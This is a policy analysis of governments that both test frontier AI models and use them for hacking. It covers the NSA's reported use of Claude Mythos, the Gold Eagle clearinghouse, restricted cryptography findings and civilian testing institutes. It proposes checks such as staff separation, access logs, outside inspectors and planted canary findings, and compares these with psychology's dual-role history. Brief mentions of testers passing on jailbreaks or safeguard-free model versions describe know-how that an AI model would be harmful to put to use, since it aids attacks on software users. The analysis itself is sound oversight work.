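The claim about attacks comes from the Financial Times, which cited people familiar with the arrangement. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt the model and help staff use it. The sources expected the model to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China and Iran, but didn't know whether the engineers were helping with active operations. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos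 AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, covers the same report and describes the agency as exploring offensive use, but calls it unclear whether any live operation had involved Mythos.

Several news organisations agree that the NSA had Mythos, but the claim of offensive use comes from one newspaper's unnamed sources. Nobody has publicly tied the model to a particular break-in. If the reports are right, the agency went from scanning its own systems to preparing attacks within about two months of the model's announcement. It would then have both helped to test the model and planned to attack with it, though this wouldn't be a tester secretly abusing access, since Anthropic apparently sent its own staff to help.

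The evidence for defensive use is firmer, because Senator Mark Warner has discussed it publicly. The Standard, citing the Associated Press, reports that Mythos found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems during tests with American intelligence agencies. Warner referred to the tests at a hearing and cited the NSA's chief, Joshua Rudd.

Microsoft was also using Mythos on its own code. ProPublica describes dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers meeting in mid-May as the company raced to fix what the model was finding. This limits what the NSA could gain by keeping a flaw secret, because Microsoft may find and fix the same flaw. If the agency kept 20 Windows flaws secret and Microsoft had a 60% chance of finding each one, Microsoft would find about 12, leaving the NSA with about 8. The review window in the June order weakens this check, because the government may have a new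 model for up to 30 days before software makers do.

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows how hard it can be to get written limits on use. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, though neither exclusion would have stopped the NSA from hacking a foreign network. A $200 million contract fell through, and Anthropic is fighting the supply-chain label in court. The department later accepted some safety clauses that OpenAI added to its own agreement, so written limits are possible.

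### Gold Eagle

The June order also created the clearinghouse now called Gold Eagle. It is meant to coordinate software scanning so that teams don't get in each other's way, find and confirm flaws, and organise repairs. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The secret framework, which The Next Web calls Gold Eagle's companion piece, determines which models need a government review.

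The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, and CISA helps manage it. The order required the Treasury to consult the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director when setting it up, but doesn't define what the NSA does after that. The NSA might only advise on which flaws foreign hackers are likely to exploit, which would require seeing very little, or it might read every submission. A ranked list of unfixed flaws in the software that banks and hospitals run would be extremely valuable to any attacker, including an American one, since foreign targets use much of the same software.

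Gold Eagle's tasks under the order all concern finding and repairing flaws, so using its files for attack would at least go against its stated purpose. Companies also send their reports voluntarily, whereas China's 48-hour rule makes reporting mandatory. But the order contains no promise to keep those reports from the NSA's hackers.

The Congressional Research Service raises two other doubts. Collecting sensitive details about models and threats gives hostile hackers a reason to attack the federal systems that hold them. It is also unclear how the government will pay for the clearinghouse, because the Treasury did not specifically request money for it for fiscal 2027.

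A staff shortage would make the security problem worse. Suppose 200,000 reports arrive in a year, about 550 a day, and the staff can handle 500 a day. After a year, about 17,500 reports would be waiting, each describing a weakness that might still be unfixed, and anyone with access to the queue could read them.

### The restricted cryptography findings

In December 2026 the government had to handle findings useful to both sides of the NSA. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Its guidance named several encryption methods to find and remove, including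 some that websites widely use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics behind the encryption, so they have always existed. They don't affect the new post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice cryptography papers Anthropic published on 30 November. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

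Everyone who uses the affected encryption has to replace it, so no single patch can fix this. The two companies expect to finish replacing their own by mid-2027, and many organisations will surely take longer. Until then, an intelligence agency that could turn the findings into a practical attack might read messages its targets think are safe, as well as old traffic it has recorded, which no later upgrade can protect.

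The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* adds that the agency wanted any such work confined to small teams that coordinated closely with it. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that the NSA didn't immediately respond when AFP asked about this. The joint statement announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

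The request has two plausible reasons. Fewer researchers would mean fewer people who could leak a dangerous method, which is the ordinary principle of least privilege. But a codebreaking agency also benefits when few people know how to break a code, and close coordination would let it learn of each new method early. The public evidence can't show which reason mattered more.

The NSA's call to replace the encryption is good evidence that it put defence first this time, because an agency that wanted to go on reading the traffic would not normally give that advice. The evidence would be stronger if only the NSA had known about the weaknesses, but two companies had already found them independently, so the NSA could not have expected them to stay secret for long.

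In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. He offers no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could answer. He argues that if the agency had found the weaknesses years ago and told the public, the world could have avoided a rushed and expensive upgrade. He also thinks the equities process probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption, in which case no other department would have had a formal chance to object to the NSA keeping them secret.

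Secrecy has made the official advice hard to check. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret. NIST, which sets the civilian encryption standards, issued one short statement that named no affected method. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. One of them, Filippo Valsorda, inferred from the agency's guidance that the secret might be an attack on a widely used family of elliptic curves, the basis of much web encryption.

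The restricted findings have already reached people outside the two companies and the US government. Soghoian reports that the internet company Cloudflare received a briefing. In Britain, Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), publicly confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, so the NCSC evidently knows enough to judge it.

The laboratories may not be able to protect the findings either. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that both companies rate at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. Reuters could not verify this. If it is true, it supports having the government hold the most dangerous findings, though the NSA's loss of EternalBlue is a reason to doubt that the government would keep them safe.

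*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how cryptocurrencies plunged during the episode and seemingly contradictory warnings left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was. By 5 December the companies and the administration were coordinating their statements. This may have calmed people, but it also left the public with no independent account from anyone who had seen the findings.

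### Civilian testers in Washington and London

When Trump signed the June order, the United States already had a civilian tester, CAISI, in the Commerce Department. It had become the government's main AI testing unit, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The order gave Commerce only a consulting role in the new process. Days later, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to De Mooy.

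The unit has kept working under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that the unit developed with the company Scale AI to measure how much a model helps with requests that could serve good or harmful ends. Scale kept the questions away from the models so that nobody could train on them. A test can therefore stay confidential without an intelligence agency running it, though tests based on the NSA's own hacking methods would need stricter secrecy.

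Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no offensive mission. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. On paper, this separates testing from attacking much more than the American arrangement does, because civilians run the tests and the intelligence agency is a partner.

The institute may also give intelligence officers access to the models. Axios reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts had said they had access to Mythos Preview through the institute, but didn't explain what they used it for. Defenders at the NCSC may, sensibly, have been checking British networks. But if GCHQ's hackers can use the same access, putting the testers in a science ministry does little to stop the government from also using the models to attack. China's reporting system has the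 same weakness, since a defensive body there passes reported flaws to the intelligence service.

The NCSC promises to disclose any flaw that outsiders report to it, but it isn't clear whether another government body counts as an outsider. The promise also covers only flaws, so it may not apply to evidence that a model is good at attacking something. Britain's intelligence inspector, IPCO, oversees the agencies that might reuse a finding, but probably has no reason to inspect the institute.

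Britain could fix much of this without reorganising anything. A minister could publish a rule that the institute shares models and unfixed findings with GCHQ only for defence, and IPCO could check that GCHQ staff obey it. The American government would have to do more, either by dividing staff within the NSA or by moving the testing to CAISI.

The secret American framework could also delay or block access to new models for the British institute, the more independent of the two governments' testers. In August, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner under the framework.

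### The government's case for doing both

The best argument for the double role is that hostile governments will use the same kind of model. According to Tom's Hardware, this was the reasoning behind the NSA's reported use of Mythos. A Semafor columnist makes a related case for the secret framework. He or she thinks nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the real value of the reviews is the head start they give the government on both offence and defence, which it would want to keep private.

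Some testing also seems to need the NSA, whose hackers can write realistic test tasks. Those tasks would reveal which defences American hackers find difficult, which is a good reason to classify them. Only people with security clearances can test a model on classified systems, where Mythos apparently found real weaknesses.

Supporters can also argue that separation would achieve little, because the NSA will get the models anyway. NSPM-11 directs agencies to give them to national security staff, and developers want government customers. Separating the testers would then deprive American hackers of some weeks of lead time without protecting anyone for long.

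But if the NSA can obtain a model as a customer, its hackers don't need the testers' copy. Testers may get things that a customer doesn't, such as a version without safeguards, the developer's notes on where the model's defences are weak, and access before software makers have had a chance to fix vulnerabilities. A government would want these most for an attack, and a developer may stop sharing them if it expects them to be used that way.

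The NSA could share its expertise with the testers without its hackers learning what the tests find. The agency could write the hacking tasks, and CAISSI could run them in a secure building and return only the scores. But a score doesn't show why a model failed, and an expert who read the transcript might notice that the test was broken. The NSA could lend CAISSI a few specialists to read transcripts, on condition that they stay away from attack teams until developers have fixed the flaws they saw.

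The arguments for letting a government both test AI models and attack with them are fairly strong reasons to let its hackers use the models, but much weaker reasons to give those hackers what testers learn in confidence.

### Safeguards that outsiders could check

A government could test AI models and also use them to attack, while still keeping its testers' findings from its attackers. The public can't observe this separation, so evidence of it would have to come from rules and records that someone outside the agency can examine. The table compares five such safeguards with what the June order contains.

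| Safeguard | What would show that it is real | What the order contains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate staff | A published rule that nobody who can see unfixed findings works for an attack team or reports to its managers | No such rule; the NSA's director, who also oversees its hackers, decides which models are covered |
| Written use limits | Public wording on what agencies may do with the model and with the findings, including any exceptions | The word "use", with no details |
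| Logs | A record of who opened which model or finding, in the custody of another body | No mention |
| Outside inspector | A named official who can read the logs, question staff and report to Congress | No mention |
| Published counts | Yearly totals of findings reported for repair, withheld, and passed to attack teams | No mention |

The secret framework may contain some of these. If it does, the government could easily get credit for them by publishing the relevant pages.

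Written limits have to come first, because an inspector can't find a violation without a rule. They should cover findings as well as access, because a rule that lets testers use a model only for evaluation would still let them pass on a jailbreak afterwards.

Logs record who opened a file but not what they told a colleague, so an inspector would need other methods too. One is to plant a harmless fake finding with a distinctive detail in the testers' files, then search the attackers' systems for that detail. If it turns up, information has passed from the testers' files to the attackers.

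De Mooy proposes yearly unclassified figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. She would also require officials to notify an inspector general or Congress if the reviewing body fails to report. Those figures would reveal delays and favouritism, but not whether officials reused what testers found. That would require counting the findings and what was done with them. Suppose an annual report showed that testers made 400 findings, sent 390 to someone who could fix them, withheld 6 and gave 4 to attack teams. If the number given to attack teams rose to 60 the next year, Congress would know to ask about the increase.

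The government recommends or demands similar checks for others. In October CAISSI, CISA and the NSA published advice for organisations that train or test AI agents, and the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists least-privilege access and independent external auditors among its recommendations. Companies that signed the administration's AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The June order sets no such deadline for the government's testers.

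Even otherwise complete safeguards could have a secret exception, as the equities process does for flaws that agencies learn about from partners. An inspector with access to the exceptions could at least count them. Congress could also put the limits on use into law, because the White House can rewrite its unpublished framework at any time and would need to tell only the participating companies.

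## What psychological assessment shows about keeping roles apart

Like AI red-teamers, psychologists look for weaknesses, but in people. An assessment can reveal what someone fears, what they hide and how they react to stress, which is as useful to an interrogator as to a therapist. The profession had rules about conflicting roles long before AI red-teaming existed. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government wanted to use psychologists' knowledge in interrogations, and these rules did little to stop it.

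### Therapists and forensic examiners

A forensic examiner assesses someone to answer a legal question, such as whether an accident caused a plaintiff's trauma. Lawyers may ask the plaintiff's own therapist to do this, since the therapist already knows the plaintiff and probably charges less. In 1997 Stuart Greenberg and Daniel Shuman argued that nobody should be both therapist and forensic examiner for the same person, and listed ten ways the roles differ. *On Wearing Two Hats* (Strasburger, Gutheil and Brodsky, 1997) reached much the same conclusion.

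A therapist can provisionally accept an implausible story, because the therapist's aim is to help the patient make sense of it. An examiner in a lawsuit has to question even plausible claims and check them against medical records, employers and witnesses. When one person does both jobs, the patient considers how each disclosure will affect the lawsuit, so the therapist learns less. Sympathy for the patient can also bias the therapist's testimony. So can money, since a therapist who predicts years of treatment may be paid to provide it.

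Many practitioners saw no problem with the double role. Strasburger and colleagues cite a 1989 survey in which forensic psychiatrists ranked it the least significant of 28 possible ethical problems. In one of the two professional bodies surveyed, 14.5% of members thought it was a problem and 71% did not. In a survey two years later on 12 proposed guidelines, psychiatrists gave the least support to one that would have extended the warning to former patients, which is roughly equivalent to a cooling-off period for testers.

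The American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law advised members to avoid the double role, but its guidelines were also unenforceable because it referred complaints to the American Psychiatric Association, which had not adopted them. In *An immodest proposal*, Shuman, Foote and colleagues (1998) observed that many therapists still willingly testified as experts for their patients, and asked whether courts should bar them from doing so.

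Some critics thought a strict rule went too far. *Psychotherapist Versus Expert Witness*, a reply to Strasburger and colleagues, favored explaining foreseeable conflicts to the patient and discussing them, instead of settling the matter "by unilateral fiat". Strasburger and colleagues themselves accepted that a small town may have only one qualified person. But separation remained the profession's standard advice, and *Identifying the forensic psychologist role* (Neal, 2017) describes an ethical obligation not to serve in both roles in the same case.

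### Rules for roles, data and tests

The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2002) is more flexible, allowing psychologists to take on a second role with the same person unless it could reasonably be expected to impair their judgement or harm that person. If law or institutional policy requires two roles in a court or administrative case, psychologists must explain at the outset what each role involves and how far confidentiality extends.

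The code treats a test's results differently from the test itself. Test data includes a person's scores, answers and behaviour during the examination. The person can have this data sent to anyone they choose, though the psychologist may refuse in order to prevent substantial harm or misuse. Without the person's permission, the psychologist may release it only if a law or court order requires it.

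Test materials are the manuals and questions, and psychologists must make reasonable efforts to keep them secure. Someone who has seen the questions can prepare answers, much as a developer could train a model on a leaked benchmark. Test materials and test data overlap, because a question sheet with a person's answers on it counts as test data. AI test transcripts have the same overlap, since they contain both the prompt and the model's answer.

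The American Psychological Association can expel members who break its ethics code. State licensing boards can do more, because they control who may practise. The association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), a draft revision, explains that boards that adopt the code may punish psychologists whether or not they belong to the association. On paper, psychologists therefore face much stronger enforcement than AI red-teamers do.

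### How resistance training became interrogation

The US military prepares some personnel for capture through SERE (survival, evasion, resistance and escape) courses. Instructors strip students, hood them, disrupt their sleep and put them in stress positions to teach them to resist an enemy who ignores the Geneva Conventions. Some of the methods came from Chinese interrogators, who used them in the Korean War to get false confessions from American prisoners. The instructors are a kind of red team, since they attack students with permission to strengthen them.

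The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) describes how the government used these methods on its own prisoners. The Joint Personnel Recovery Agency, which oversaw the courses, had a defensive mission and no expertise in interrogation. In December 2001 the Defense Department's lawyers asked it for information on "exploiting" detainees. In April 2002 its senior SERE psychologist, Bruce Jessen, circulated a draft plan for doing so. The committee took his initiative as a sign that the agency's leaders wanted a larger role, so the pressure did not come only from above.

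In July 2002 the lawyers asked for the techniques themselves, and one lawyer later confirmed that one purpose was to "reverse engineer" the techniques. The agency sent a list that included waterboarding, and a psychologist's memo on the training's long-term effects on students. Jay Bybee, who ran the Justice Department office that advises the government on the law, said he used an assessment of those effects in a legal opinion dated 1 August. A separate opinion he signed that day defined torture very narrowly.

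The assessment was about volunteers. The schools screened students beforehand, limited how long and how often instructors could use certain techniques, and had psychologists ready to step in. Students could stop a technique at any time with a special phrase. Prisoners had not volunteered and had none of these protections, so the safety of the training was weak evidence that the interrogations would be safe.

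By August 2002 Jessen was working for the CIA with James Mitchell, another psychologist who had worked in the SERE programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report found that neither man had been an interrogator or had specialist knowledge of al-Qaeda. They helped design the CIA's interrogation programme, used its techniques on prisoners and assessed the prisoners' psychological state. Their company received $81 million. The CIA replied that it would have been derelict not to use them, because their expertise was so unusual.

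According to the same report, CIA headquarters said in January 2003 that whoever administered the techniques to a prisoner could not also write the official psychological assessment of him. That June, the CIA nevertheless sent Mitchell and Jessen to interrogate Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the main planner of the September 2001 attacks, and to assess his psychological stability. The CIA had written the rule itself, and no outside body was in a position to object to the assignment.

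### The consultants at Guantánamo

The military did something similar at its prison in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, where in 2002 it set up a team of behavioural science consultants, initially a psychiatrist and a psychologist, to advise interrogators. That September, some of the prison's behavioural scientists and interrogators attended training by SERE instructors at Fort Bragg. Two of the behavioural scientists then drafted a memo proposing new techniques. One of them told the Senate Armed Services Committee that pressure to be tougher was growing, and that a memo without coercive techniques "wasn't going to go very far".

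Bloche and Marks (2005) found in *Doctors and Interrogators at Guantanamo Bay* that the consultants wrote psychological profiles of detainees for interrogators, watched interrogations and gave feedback. One approach they were taught relied on stress tailored to a detainee's phobias, personality and religious beliefs. The first psychologist on the team, Major John Leso, specialised in judging whether aviators were fit to fly. He attended part of the interrogation of Mohammed al-Qahtani, who many suspected had been meant to join the September 2001 hijackers.

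Medical staff supplied information for all this. Under an August 2002 order, what detainees told them was not confidential, and they had to pass on anything useful to a military or national security mission, even if nobody asked. The only limit on their role in intelligence gathering was that they could not interrogate detainees themselves. Bloche and Marks concluded that interrogators had access to medical records until at least early 2003, and that the consultants routinely had access to health information.

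The Pentagon denied misusing medical files. BioEdge's *US doctors cooperating in detainee interrogation, says NEJM* reports that its senior health official, William Winkenwerder, called the article "an outrageous distortion". A Navy-led inquiry had found that access to medical information at Guantánamo was carefully controlled. The written order is strong evidence against that finding, though it can't show how often staff obeyed it or what interrogators did with each record.

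The military later separated the jobs of doctor and consultant, but information could still pass from one to the other. An Army memo of May 2005 urged consultants to stay out of detainees' medical care except in emergencies, but it still described interpreting excerpts from medical records as part of their work. In June 2006 a Pentagon instruction made the separation a general rule, while continuing to let medical staff disclose information for lawful intelligence purposes.

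These rules probably made some difference. A detainee no longer had to wonder whether the person treating him would also advise his interrogator, and a doctor had a written reason to refuse to do both. But an AI laboratory or agency that copied this arrangement would assign testing and attacking to different people while still letting them share files.

### The Hoffman report

In 2005 the American Psychological Association appointed a task force to consider whether its members could help with interrogations. Most of the task force's voting members had ties to the military or the intelligence agencies. It concluded that psychologists could ethically help if they kept the interrogations safe, legal and effective. This made psychologists a safeguard, but Bloche and Marks warned that interrogators might become more aggressive because they expected a health professional to tell them when to stop.

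The ethics code was also weak on this point, because from June 2003 to June 2010 it let psychologists follow the law if they could not reconcile the law with the code. This clause took effect too late to explain what happened in 2002, but it covered much of the period when consultants were working. A profession can't restrain a government that already has a favourable legal opinion if its members may follow the law over the code.

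In 2014 the association hired David Hoffman, a lawyer and former prosecutor, to investigate. In his July 2015 report, he found that association officials, chiefly the ethics director, Stephen Behnke, had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the association's guidance from restricting interrogators more than the department's own rules did. Hoffman thought a main motive was to please the department, a large employer of psychologists. He also thought the association's officials had good reason to suspect abuses and avoided learning about them, though he did not find that they knew of particular ones.

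Behnke and four others named in the report, three of them former military psychologists, sued Hoffman, his law firm and the association for defamation in 2017. They argued that Hoffman had disregarded Pentagon policies that already prohibited abusive interrogation by the time the task force met. If so, guidance that matched the department's rules would not have permitted abuse. This is a serious objection to the claim that the officials meant to protect abusive methods. It matters less to the question of independence, because a professional body that only repeats the employer's rules offers no protection if the employer changes them.

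In August 2015 the American Psychological Association's council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. The only vote against came from Larry James, a former Army psychologist who had served at Guantánamo and later joined the lawsuit. The ban did not cover ordinary police questioning. A year later the association added an explicit ban on torture and cruel treatment to the enforceable part of its code, which still does not mention interrogation. The full revision of the code was still a draft in August 2026, according to the association's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

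The military sharply reduced psychologists' role at Guantánamo within months of the vote, so the association's rules could influence an employer. But this was easier in 2015 than it would have been in 2002, because President Obama had banned the harshest methods in 2009 and the government had much less use for the consultants.

### Who managed to stop it

The most effective objections came from people who did not answer to the interrogators. In late 2002, lawyers for all four military services questioned the legality of the interrogation techniques requested at Guantánamo. The legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff began a full review but said she was told to stop because the Defense Department's top lawyer, William Haynes, was worried about who might see the services' objections. On 2 December, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved 15 of the 18 techniques.

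Criminal investigators at Guantánamo belonged to a separate task force, whose leaders opposed the methods and told their agents to stay away from them. Being separate allowed the investigators to refuse to take part, which the prison's own staff would have found much harder, but it did not stop anyone else from using the methods.

Alberto Mora, the Navy's top civilian lawyer, had more success. On 15 January 2003 he told Haynes that unless the techniques were suspended, he would sign a memo that day recording his legal concerns. Rumsfeld withdrew his approval within hours. Mora had no power to forbid anything, but he was too senior for Haynes to ignore, and a signed memo would have been hard to deny later. An inspector who can record objections where others will read them may be nearly as useful as one with a veto.

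By then the methods had spread. A copy of Rumsfeld's approval had reached Afghanistan, where interrogators kept relying on it after he withdrew it, and units in Iraq adopted rules based on the Afghan ones. In September 2003 the resistance-training agency sent a team to Iraq, and some of its members took part in abusive interrogations. One member, Colonel Steven Kleinman, intervened to stop some of the interrogations.

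The agency's parent command waited until September 2004 to put in writing that "offensive" use of the agency's knowledge was outside its role. That was 33 months after the first request and several months after photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq became public. The Senate committee approved its report four years later, and the Defense Department then spent months reviewing it for declassification before Levin (2009) announced its release in *Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody*. An outside check this slow can establish who was responsible, but it can't protect anyone while the abuse is happening.

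Visits were a weak substitute, because guests on a one-day tour can ask good questions but can't check the answers against files they haven't seen. In October 2005 the Pentagon invited civilian doctors, psychologists and ethicists to Guantánamo. *Glimpses of Guantanamo* (2005) describes a briefing of more than two hours from the camp's commander, then a bus ride into the camp as the visitors looked out for detainees.

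The agency's history shows that putting defensive work in a separate organisation may not stop others from exploiting it. The agency was separate from the interrogators, had a defensive charter, and gave its staff other work to do. It still handed over its methods when senior officials asked, because both sides answered to the Secretary of Defense and no law forbade the transfer. The NSA's testers and hackers are even less separate, since they share a director.

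### Where the comparison with AI fails

Patients usually have the right to refuse a psychological assessment, decide who sees the results and complain if the psychologist breaks the rules. Nobody has comparable rights over an AI finding. A developer can set terms by contract, but an exploit would mostly harm a product's users, who don't know the finding exists. In this respect they are more like the detainees than ordinary patients. Psychology's rules worked worst for people who could neither consent nor complain, which is a reason to give someone the job of complaining on users' behalf.

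A person's fears also can't be patched the way an AI model's weaknesses can. A detainee who is afraid of dogs will probably still be afraid next year, so what a psychologist knows about him stays dangerous indefinitely. A tester's separation from attackers can usually end once the weakness is fixed, but a therapist's duty of confidentiality doesn't expire.

A browser flaw also endangers everyone who uses the browser, not just one person as a psychological profile does. The resistance-training methods were closer to a software flaw because they worked on people in general and spread from one prison to another. Of all findings in AI or psychology, general techniques probably most need a rule against reuse, because no single repair makes them harmless.

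Finally, psychologists can lose their licences, whereas red-teamers have no licence and can work for another firm if one dismisses them. But the threat of losing a licence achieved little in these cases. New York's licensing authority declined to act against Leso, and the Texas board dismissed a complaint against Mitchell. The American Psychological Association closed its own case against Leso without charges after about seven years. It had no power over Mitchell after he resigned his membership in 2006, and Jessen had never been a member.

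Licensing boards depend on evidence, and much of the evidence in these cases was classified. The boards also had to decide whether advising an interrogator counted as practising psychology, and New York's authority thought it did not. Licensing AI red-teamers would raise both problems whenever a tester worked for an intelligence agency. The licensing rules would have to state that passing on a finding is part of the licensed work, and the board would need members with clearance to read the files.
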